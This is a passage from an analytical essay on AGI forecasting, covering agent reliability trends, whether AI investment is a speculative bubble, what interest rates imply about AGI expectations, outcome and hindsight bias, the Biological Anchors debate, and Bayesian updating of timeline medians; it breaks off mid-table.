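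METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate of how much delay the march of nines could add. In the spring of 2026, the longest 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, an eighth as long. That ratio implies an exponent b of about two thirds in METR's formula. With that exponent, the horizon must grow about 1,000-fold, or double ten times, to raise success on tasks of a fixed length from 50% to 99%. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take three years. Each further nine would take another 18 months, slightly less than Karpathy's two years per nine at Tesla.

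On these figures, AI would succeed at 99% of METR's 27-hour tasks by about the end of 2029, and at 99.9% by the middle of 2031. This estimate is fragile because METR measures success rates near 50% much more precisely than those near 100%, the trend may slow, and models fail some tasks every time. Still, if the present pace lasts, requiring much higher reliability need not add decades to a timeline. The delay could be much longer for messy work, where nobody has measured a comparable trend.

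### Karpathy's change of mind

Steady progress in reliability can make a tool useful quite suddenly, so Karpathy's reversal two months after the interview does not necessarily contradict his argument from self-driving. Wiblin suggests that the new agents had become just reliable enough at each step to complete tasks with many steps.

Suppose a programming job has 100 steps and one serious mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish the job 13% of the time. At 99.5%, it will finish 61% of the time. Its error rate per step has fallen by a factor of four, which is less than one of Karpathy's nines, but a programmer who once found the agent a waste of time may now use it every day.

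A taxi service with those success rates would be unsafe, but a programmer can check a coding agent's work by reading the code and running the tests, then ask it to try again. Karpathy's comparison failed for coding tools because he assumed that agents had to be about as reliable as cars before people would find them useful. He had also admitted that his estimate of a decade was mostly intuition from 15 years in the field.

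Karpathy's new view concerned tools that skilled people supervise, and he gave no new date for AGI when he discussed them. His original forecast was about agents that a company could employ like an intern or a member of staff. In November 2026, no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and the decade in his forecast runs until 2035.

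## Is AI investment a speculative mania, and would that make short timelines wrong?

Companies spent billions on self-driving cars years before they had a service to sell. They are now spending far more on AI, about $600 billion in 2026 by Wiblin's estimate, and some central bankers worry that investors have gone too far. Even if they have, that isn't enough reason to dismiss short AGI timelines as part of the same excitement, because investors can pay too much for a technology that works.

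### How to recognise a mania

In a speculative mania, or bubble, investors pay far more for assets than future earnings will justify. Nobody knows those earnings at the time, so researchers look for conditions that came before past manias.

Some inventions, such as lasers and FM radio, became large businesses without a bubble, while aeroplanes and broadcast radio produced one. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch explain the difference with four factors: uncertainty about how anyone will make money, companies devoted purely to the technology, inexperienced investors, and a compelling story about the future. They score each technology from 0 to 8, and a higher score means a bubble is more likely.

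Their book opens with eToys, an online toy shop whose chief executive boasted in February 2000 that it was losing money fast on purpose. He claimed revenue was growing 40% a month. Investors valued the company at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the established retailer Toys "R" Us, and it went bankrupt a year later.

The economist Carlota Perez sees manias as a normal stage of technological revolutions, which in her account last 50 to 60 years. Technology Magazine's *What Is Carlota Perez's Deployment Framework?* (2026) summarises the stages. Speculators first pay for new infrastructure in an "installation period". A crash follows, governments regulate, and the technology then spreads through the economy in a "deployment period". On this view, one should expect a crash about halfway through a successful revolution. The framework is less useful for predicting when a crash will come, because a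 boom that has not yet crashed also fits it.

Debt matters too, because a company that has borrowed heavily can fail after a fairly small disappointment. Circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customers, also matters. If a chipmaker puts $10 billion into an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid for anything.

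### What the figures show in late 2026

Revenue is the best evidence that the boom is more than speculation. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and OpenAI's was about $50 billion a month later. Their combined annualized revenue had been $30 billion at the start of the year. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) thought in August that the two companies were growing at least as fast as any company of their size ever had. Forecasters had already underestimated AI revenue in 2025.

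Profit on each sale distinguishes Anthropic from eToys better than revenue growth does. Anthropic's revenue rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, or about 25% a month, but eToys claimed even faster growth. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models for customers rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. That margin excludes the cost of research and training, so the company could still lose money overall, but it isn't attracting customers by charging less for its models than it costs to run them.

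OpenAI's figures are less encouraging. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the company's annualized revenue at $50 billion in October, which means outsiders had been overestimating it by 40%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no growth in the following two months, and quarterly revenue nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Anthropic's filing also warns that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*. In July, Wiblin thought the two companies were on track for more than $200 billion by the end of the year, but to reach that they would now have to grow by half in a month.

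Prices of older chips also suggest strong demand. Over the past decade the cost of a given amount of computation fell by about 30% a year, so renting a chip should cost about half as much after two years. Instead, the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, to slightly above its level two years earlier. Many AI chips are still in full use six to eight years after they were made, which gives their owners longer to recover the cost.

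Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it announced in November, double the figure of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. These results are weak evidence on whether AI is profitable, because Nvidia's sales are other companies' capital spending. Chip rents are weak evidence for a similar reason, since AI companies spending investors' money could push rents up even if their own customers paid very little.

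Revenue is still far below spending. Wiblin estimates that the data centres built with 2026's $600 billion of spending must eventually bring in about $600 billion a year to give investors a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn a little over a fifth of that. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since Google, Meta and others also use their data centres for their own products, but the investment still depends on several more years of rapid revenue growth.

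Companies have also made promises they can keep only if that growth happens. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The amount due by then averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's current annualized revenue.

| Measure | AI in late 2026 | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about profits | Customers pay, but nobody knows which companies will keep the profits | Mania |
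| Pure AI companies | The public has been able to buy Anthropic's shares since November | Mania |
| Inexperienced investors | More household savings are in AI through investment funds | Mania, weakly |
| Compelling story | AGI within a few years | Mania |
| Revenue | More than quadrupled in 2026, though OpenAI's has stalled | Real demand |
| Gross margins | High and rising at Anthropic | Real demand |
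| Rents for older chips | Rising when they would normally fall | Real demand, with some doubt |
| Revenue compared with capital spending | About a fifth at the two leading companies | Mania |
| Debt and commitments | Large and growing | Mania |
| Circular financing | Enough to obscure how much real demand there is | Mania |

The story can move prices by itself. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which AI had replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. The memo contained no new facts about AI, but it went viral, and share prices fell at about the same time.

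Central banks are worried mainly about prices and borrowing. In its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) says that valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, AI companies are taking on more debt, and circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to judge. The bank also fears that a change in the story about AI could make prices fall abruptly (Xinhua, *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics*, 2026). Its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, warned that this would hurt ordinary savers (The Brussels Times, *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors*, 2026). US Federal Reserve officials have also raised risks to financial stability from AI (Central Banking, *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble*, 2026). But the ECB also thinks AI may deliver large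 productivity gains.

Customers evidently want the product, while the financing looks speculative. That combination is common in the history of technology.

### Overpriced shares, useless technology and distant AGI

People who call AI a bubble may mean that AI stocks are overpriced, that AI is not very useful, or that AGI is far off. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

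The internet is the standard example of a speculative bubble around a real technology. The crash that began in March 2000 destroyed more than $5 trillion in market value, according to Economic Historian's *The Narrative Life of a Bubble*. Yet fibre-optic cable that seemed wildly excessive in 2001 was in full use by 2010, according to Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question*. Dambisa Moyo, writing on interest.co.nz, gives railways and canals as earlier examples of real technologies that attracted speculators. Investors who bought at the peak could be ruined even if they were right about what the technology would do.

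High prices for AI shares may be rational. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for its preface, models investors who fear that AI will take away their income. AI shares would pay most if that happened, so these investors have reason to pay more for them than expected profits alone would justify, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. High prices would then partly reflect fear of powerful AI.

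The claim that AI is of little use is now the hardest of the three to defend, because businesses are paying more than $100 billion a year for AI. But usefulness doesn't settle when AGI will arrive either, just as spreadsheet sales weren't a sign that AGI was near.

A crash could happen even if short timelines are right. Advance's *The AI bubble with four clocks out of sync* describes a scenario in which AI matures in 2032 and businesses adopt it widely by 2038, but investors need proof of profits by 2028 and so sell several years too early.

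A crash would probably be only weak evidence against short timelines. Suppose a forecaster thinks a crash by 2028 has a 50% chance if AGI is far off and a 35% chance if it is near. The likelihood ratio against near AGI is then about 1.4, so a forecaster who gave near AGI a 50% chance should lower that to about 41% after a crash. These numbers are invented, but a much larger ratio is hard to justify because past manias collapsed around technologies that succeeded. If share prices fell because models had stopped improving, the lack of improvement would be strong evidence against near AGI, and the fall in prices would add almost nothing.

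### How long could a crash delay AGI?

A crash could delay AGI by cutting the money available for computation. Timelines that extrapolate from the growth of effective compute depend on continued funding.

As a rough illustration, suppose AGI needs a thousand times more effective compute than today's largest training runs use. In the figures used earlier to check Cotra's forecast, the compute available for training grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, and better algorithms contributed another factor of 3.0.

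| What happens to spending | Years until a thousandfold gain | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | 2.9 | – |
| Training computation stays flat for three years, then grows as before | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Training computation stays flat indefinitely | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| It stays flat and algorithms improve only twofold a year | 10.0 | 7.1 |

The last case is plausible because researchers need computation to test new algorithms, and some algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs. If AGI needs far more than a thousandfold gain, the delays grow in proportion, except in the case where spending recovers.

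Creative Strategies distinguishes a fall in valuations from a sudden stop in funding across the industry. If only valuations fell, stronger companies could buy bankrupt rivals' data centres cheaply and carry on. A funding stop would be more serious because new chips and power supplies take years to plan. Companies as profitable as Google could continue without outside money, but those with commitments like Anthropic's might not be able to.

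If AI investment is a mania, forecasters have good reason to add some probability to later dates. But they have little reason to move their median from the 2030s to the 2080s unless they also think existing methods can't reach AGI at any affordable scale.

### Why near AGI should raise interest rates

Share prices are a poor guide to whether investors expect AGI, but interest rates may be a better one. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or financial markets were badly wrong.

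They developed the reasoning in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People save so that they can spend more later. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects AI to have killed everyone by then. In both cases people save less and borrow more, so lenders can charge more. The simplest version, called the Ramsey rule, is:

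r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ measures impatience, including the risk of dying before spending one's savings. σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%. Chow and colleagues define beneficial transformative AI as technology that raises growth to more than 30% a year, which would give a rate above 31%.

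Their data support the direction of the effect more than its size. Across dozens of countries, real rates rose by only about half a point on average for each additional point of growth that professional forecasters expected. At that ratio, 30% growth would imply a real rate of around 17%. Expected growth also explained only a small part of the variation in rates.

Share prices are harder to interpret because good news about AI could raise or lower them. Extinction would make shares worthless, a government might seize the profits from AGI, and higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today.

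### How much probability could a low rate hide?

The rates of 17% or 31% assume that investors are certain. Investors who thought transformative AI was merely possible would demand much less. Suppose they give it a probability q of arriving well before a bond matures. If it does arrive, the bond's repayment is worth almost nothing to them, because they will be either enormously rich or dead. The bond is then worth only about (1 − q) times its usual price, and its yearly yield over T years rises by roughly:

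−ln(1 − q) / T

| Probability of transformative AI | Rise in a 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

On 31 March 2026 the American 30-year real interest rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, as Halperin noted in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He considered it within the normal historical range and far below what it would be if investors shared Silicon Valley's beliefs. That rules out investors being nearly certain of transformative AI, but they could still think it moderately likely. If the rate would have been 2% without any prospect of transformative AI, 2.75% implies that investors give it a probability of about 20%. A 50% probability would require a rate without that prospect of about 0.4%, which is low but higher than long-term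 real rates were during the pandemic.

Nobody knows what the rate would be without AI, so it is more useful to ask whether news about AI has been pushing rates up.

### Rates fell when new models came out

So far, bond yields don't seem to have risen when AGI forecasts moved earlier, although Chow and colleagues predicted that they would. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released major models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that coincided with the Metaculus forecast for AGI moving earlier.

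Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but in three-day windows around AI releases, each of their four estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. They attribute about a fifth of the rise to news about government budgets and call the rest a puzzle.

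The simple theory implies that each new model made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. If the effects simply added up, 30 releases would have lowered it by nearly three points. Most investors can't have thought the chance was that high in 2022, so the theory is probably missing something.

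One possibility is that most people would not share in the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, because workers who depend on wages and own no shares save heavily before AI replaces them. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. Blockworks explains that people in that model race to invest before AI arrives, and rates rise to as much as 16%. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", and that range is wide enough to make it hard to infer timelines from bond yields.

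Some indirect evidence suggests that the distribution of gains matters. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up study that Andrews and Farboodi cite, found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Open models presumably spread the benefits more widely.

Government bonds may also have become safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron use official US budget estimates to show that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. A government with healthier finances can borrow more cheaply, so yields could fall on good news about AI even if investors expect faster growth.

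### Why investors might not act on short timelines

Another objection is that even investors who were sure of short timelines would have little reason to bet on them in the bond market. If they bet that rates will rise and other investors notice only when AGI arrives, they will collect their winnings when they are already rich or about to die. It would make more sense to spend more now, but a few people's extra spending is far too small to move interest rates. The bet is attractive only if they expect other investors to change their minds well before AGI arrives. That could happen, but they might lose money for years first.

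This objection weakens the claim that low interest rates show AGI is far off, though it doesn't weaken the claim that most investors don't expect it soon. Investors have money at stake, and Chow and colleagues found that higher long-term real rates tended to come before faster growth in four countries. But that evidence comes from ordinary changes in growth, and the data include nothing like AGI.

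The test also concerns 30% growth, which AGI might not produce for a long time. AI could match skilled people at nearly all cognitive work while factories, laboratories and regulators still took years to act on its results. Halperin thinks a boom like the one in the late 1990s is quite plausible, in which AI companies earn a great deal but growth stays far below 30%. Even 5% growth, which he would find astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

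## Can later events show whether a forecaster updated rationally?

If AGI arrived in 2029, people with short timelines would look wiser than the investors who ignored them, even if some had reached the right date by bad reasoning. Someone who takes a date from a podcast will sometimes be right, and about one in ten events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance won't happen.

Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision or forecast by how things turned out rather than by what was known at the time. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was.

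### Two experiments on judging the past

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students knew this risk. They rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points.

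Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey questioned afterwards said outcomes should not count, but those seven still showed the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart cases with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The effect was large, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should be ignored.

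In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, people favoured the worse decision-maker. Participants imagined a fellow student drawing cards for both of them, with each red card winning them $20 apiece. The student drew first from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. So a student who lost both draws had chosen better than one who won both. Yet after two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less willing.

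*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment on hindsight. Students read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and some were also told that one of four possible outcomes had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage. Students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons across several such events, the reported outcome seemed more likely to students who had been told it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The gap was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff told other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

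This result is less secure than Baron and Hershey's. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's online record of replications lists one successful attempt, with 890 people, and two failed ones.

Fischhoff also describes a study in which people were asked, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, if they believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. People who now recall expecting AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2026 could be making the same mistake, since hardly anyone wrote down such a forecast.

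### The dispute over Biological Anchors

Forecasters have argued about how to judge Cotra's 2020 report, which gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits the report's structure because he thinks AI has since improved fairly smoothly with effective compute, as Cotra assumed. He thinks the date was too late mainly because the report underestimated algorithmic progress.

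Alexander doesn't excuse the result. Several smaller errors pointed in the same direction, and Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. He also thinks Yudkowsky was basically right in one of his arguments against the report, that AGI could come before 2050 either because existing methods succeeded or because researchers found better ones first. Having two routes raises the chance of success. If they had independent chances of 40% and 30%, for example, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%.

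A critic on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI forecasters, replied that forecasts should be judged by their accuracy. By that standard, the critic argued, Cotra's forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's was much better, no matter how much careful work went into her report.

The critic also argued that the method could not support any date. Multiplying rough guesses works if each guess is roughly right. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, typically give a product off by a factor of about five, because some of the errors cancel. But if one guess is unrelated to the quantity it is meant to estimate, the product can be off by any amount. The critic's example was the evolution anchor, which mostly counts computation in the nervous systems of nematode worms. The critic concluded that a forecaster who has only guesses like that should not publish a number.

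Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, made a related charge against Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the report. He believed that the foundation had reached its long timelines by invalid reasoning and had let them control its funding, and he invited people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong. In the later discussion, he said that admitting ignorance is better than giving wrong numbers.

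One participant in that discussion answered that Yudkowsky had implied numbers of his own. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Together these suggest a median between 2028 and 2030, though both were partly jokes. The participant thought Yudkowsky's forecast will look better than Cotra's if AI that could kill everyone and run the economy arrives before 2037, and worse if it arrives later. They gave arrival before 2037 a 55% chance, which put Yudkowsky very slightly ahead.

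Alexander is right that a detailed model is useful even when its answer is wrong, because other people can find and replace the faulty part, which they can't do with a hint about kindergarten. The critic is also right that effort and detail don't make a forecast accurate, and that averaging meaningless estimates doesn't produce a meaningful one.

But both of them treat Cotra's date as already refuted, although AGI has not arrived and 2050 is 24 years away. The error in her estimate of algorithmic progress has been measured, but the case against the date itself rests largely on other people's current forecasts. If hype has made those forecasts too early, they are a poor standard for judging hers.

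Vague predictions make this problem worse. Yudkowsky expected some new discovery to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. The critic thinks reasoning models were such a discovery, while Alexander thinks they were too small a change to count. Yudkowsky had not specified what would count, so each can fit the same events to his own view.

Funders still need an estimate even if forecasters refuse to publish one, because any decision about how much to spend on preparing for AGI implies some view of how soon it might come. In the same discussion, Karnofsky argued that good decisions don't always need precise forecasts. He thought a 10% to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action, and he had asked what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. A sensible compromise between Alexander and the critic would be to publish the number with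 a wide range and say plainly how little evidence supports it.

### How much one outcome can prove

Suppose forecaster A gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and forecaster B gave it 50%. If AGI arrives by then, the likelihood ratio is 5 to 1 in B's favour (50% to 10%), and someone who began with no preference between the two forecasts should end up 83% confident in B's. If it doesn't, the ratio is only 1.8 to 1 in A's favour (90% to 50%), and the same person should end up 64% confident in A's.

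These ratios compare the forecasters' probabilities and are little help in judging the reasoning behind them. Suppose today's evidence justifies a 30% probability of AGI by 2030, but B says 50% because of a vivid demonstration. If AGI does arrive by 2030, which should happen three times in ten, B will still look better than a careful forecaster who said 30%.

A larger set of independent questions on which A and B disagreed by this much would help. A set of about nine would be enough on average to favour B by 100 to 1 if B's probabilities were right, and a set of about 13 would be enough to favour A by as much if A's were right.

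AI forecasts are far from independent, because the same advances in training affect many results at once. When every pair of forecasting errors has a correlation of r, n questions tell us as much about a forecaster's average error as this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

If each pair of questions has a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that above two. The 0.5 figure is invented, but the example shows why a long list of correct AI predictions can be much weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems.

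### Praise for boldness and praise for caution

Many people now praise forecasters who expected fast progress. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, attributes much of their success to taking steady exponential trends seriously even when the conclusions sounded like science fiction. That was a good method if they had reasons to expect the trends to last. But most of their correct predictions rest on the same trends, so they are not independent of one another.

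Their skill also may not carry over to other subjects. Nardo reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo published in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then develop into agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions did not, such as a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines. The date of AGI depends partly on regulation, investment and the supply of chips, so a good record on technical questions only partly supports a forecast of that date.

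Cautious forecasters got similar praise in 2025, when the Metaculus date moved later. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* mentions a Harper's article from that September which judged that AI was hitting a wall. That judgment seemed reasonable to many readers that autumn but looked poor a few months later, after coding agents improved, though the author's evidence and reasoning had not changed. Forecasters who moved their dates later because reasoning models did worse than they expected on messy work had a real reason, and the progress of 2026 doesn't make it a bad one.

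The participant who compared Cotra with Yudkowsky also suggested that Cotra will deserve credit for resisting very short timelines if those turn out to be wrong. She would deserve credit for the date, but less for the reasoning behind it. If AGI arrives in 2050, her median will have been exactly right even though one of its main inputs was far too low.

### What can be judged before AGI arrives

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can sometimes be fair evidence about a decision. A good result may suggest that the decision-maker knew something the judge doesn't, and a series of similar decisions can reveal the true odds. AGI can arrive only once, so its arrival can't provide such a series. Hidden knowledge matters more when forecasters publish little of their reasoning, because readers have little except results to judge them by. Readers can check the reasoning itself when a forecaster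 publishes it in full, as Cotra did.

One test is whether each piece of evidence would have looked different if AGI had been nearer. Cotra estimated that AI algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they gave almost no information about the state of AI in 2020. Anyone could have noticed this when Cotra's report came out, and Alexander asked whether everyone had missed it.

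*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* applies the same kind of test to Yudkowsky's side, arguing that it was unreasonable in the early 2000s to be very confident in a very sudden jump in AI ability, because the arguments for it had significant gaps and left many possible objections unanswered. That criticism holds whether or not such a jump happens.

Intermediate predictions are a second check if they follow from the same reasoning as the AGI date. Cotra's assumptions about spending and algorithms could both be tested within five years, and one proved much more accurate than the other. Yudkowsky offered much less to test, and his statements about timelines struck Karnofsky as vague and hard to interpret.

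Readers can also check how much uncertainty a forecaster admitted. In 2021 Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He could sympathise with someone who said 40% or 50% for 2036, he added, but not with someone who went higher. He now puts it at more than 50% by about 2031. By giving such a wide range for 2036, he warned readers not to rely heavily on his figures. But the range included both 10% and 50%, so whether or not transformative AI arrives by 2036, the result could not count much against it.

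If a success would raise a forecaster's probability of early AGI, a failure should lower it, as conservation of expected evidence requires. A forecaster who raises their estimate after every success but explains away every failure is biased, regardless of when AGI arrives. So is a sceptic who dismisses every solved benchmark as unrepresentative but takes every weak model as proof that progress has stopped.

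The participant who inferred Yudkowsky's dates made this kind of complaint about him, saying he had repeatedly attacked the 2050 forecast but hardly ever criticised very short ones. Yudkowsky replied that he had long told people to stop trading timelines altogether, and that he had disliked the title *AI 2027* but hadn't objected because he thought it would have no effect. One of the scenario's creators said the team would probably have changed the title if he had asked, and Yudkowsky then said his silence may have been a mistake.

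## What should a well-calibrated forecaster have done from 2020 to 2026?

We can judge forecasters without relying on the outcome by asking what someone with good forecasting habits would have believed at each date, using only what was public then. There is no single right answer, because people start from different priors and disagree about how much each result proves, but some ways of updating are much easier to defend than others.

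A careful forecaster would extend measured trends, but not indefinitely. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By that rule, five years of steady progress is weak evidence about the next thirty.

The forecaster would also spread probability across several models, because every model leaves something out. Cold Takes, Karnofsky's blog, describes two possibilities that Cotra's Biological Anchors report omits. AGI could take far longer if some crucial tasks lack training data, or come far sooner if a breakthrough made massive trial and error unnecessary.

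The earlier arguments also imply that a forecaster should give uncertain inputs as ranges, treat results with a common cause as roughly one piece of evidence, and, after each year without AGI, remove the probability they had put on that year.

### Hobbhahn's criticism of Biological Anchors

Hobbhahn (2022) pointed out in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that Cotra broke the rule about ranges. Besides the fixed rate for algorithms, Cotra had used a single value for how fast the price of computation would fall, which made the model's range of dates too narrow. Hobbhahn also thought Cotra had left out better software for AI chips and the help that AI would give to AI research, and had given too much weight to the evolution and genome anchors. Hobbhahn expected hardware to improve more slowly than Cotra had assumed, which would lengthen timelines, but later decided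 that this was probably wrong.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's personal view | Hobbhahn's best guess with Cotra's method | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years for algorithms to double effective compute | 2 to 3.5 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1 to 1.3 |
| 10% date | 2032 | 2028 | 2025 | before 2025 |
| Median date | 2052 | 2041 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 75% date | 2085 | 2058 | 2052 | 2038 |

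Hobbhahn's best guess for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency was 1.3 years, or about 16 months. Cotra had started from that figure and then lengthened it, so Hobbhahn's guess mostly undid the adjustment. Later measurements for language models gave about eight months, so Hobbhahn's estimate was also too long.

Using a range of halving times would have helped a forecaster in 2020 more than choosing a better single number. The halving times published by then ranged from six to 36 months. With Cotra's other inputs unchanged, the simplified formula used earlier turns that range into dates from 2031 to 2041. The amount of computation AGI needs was far more uncertain than the halving time, so a good forecast would still have included many late dates. But it would have given the early 2030s a real chance, even without any information from after 2020.

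Hobbhahn's personal forecast was later and wider than the adjusted model's because it allowed for wars, economic crises and unknown problems. A year later, Hobbhahn had moved the median to 2030 or earlier and gave substantial probability to AI being able to automate most current jobs before 2026, which didn't happen. Hobbhahn credited several of these changes to Kokotajlo's arguments, so their forecasts are not independent.

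### The same evidence from two starting points

Cotra's 2020 probabilities can serve as one prior. For comparison, a hypothetical sceptic gives AGI only a 20% chance before 2050.

| AGI arrives | Cotra's prior | Sceptic's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2029 | 8% | 3% |
| 2030 to 2035 | 7% | 3% |
| 2036 to 2049 | 32% | 14% |
| 2050 to 2099 | 31% | 47% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 22% | 33% |

If the probability is even within each period, the medians are 2055 and 2082. (Cotra's smoother curve gives 2052.)

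Let R be how many times more likely the new evidence is if AGI comes before 2036 than if it comes after 2050. To update, the forecaster multiplies the first two rows by R and the third by the square root of R, leaves the last two unchanged, and rescales the rows to total 100%. With R at 3, Cotra's rows become 24, 21, 55, 31 and 22 before rescaling, and the median becomes 2044.

By the end of 2022, language models had beaten forecasts on MATH and MMLU by wide margins, a little extra training had made them follow instructions, and ChatGPT had shown that many people wanted such a product. All of this pointed towards earlier dates. But most of it came from one cause, larger language models, so a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 3 for all the evidence together seems fair.

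GPT-4, the first reasoning models, o3's jump in mathematics, better measurements of algorithmic progress and METR's first time-horizon trend all appeared between then and early 2025. The trends Cotra had relied on were running faster than expected, but nobody knew whether reasoning would extend beyond problems with checkable answers. Another 1.5 to 3 is defensible.

Progress in the rest of 2025 was mostly on trend, which is evidence against very early dates and led Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, to push back his forecast. A ratio of 0.5 to 0.8 is reasonable for the first row only, and a fifth of that row should also be removed because 2025 passed without AGI.

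The evidence from 2026 was the strongest. AI solved famous open problems, coding agents took on long projects, and METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. But models failed to invent a training method as good as a human one, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A ratio of 3 to 8 reflects both the advances and the shortfalls.

| Date | Ratio for the new evidence | Median from Cotra's prior | Median from the sceptic's prior |
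|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | – | 2055 | 2082 |
| End of 2022 | 1.5 to 3 | 2044 to 2048 | 2070 to 2079 |
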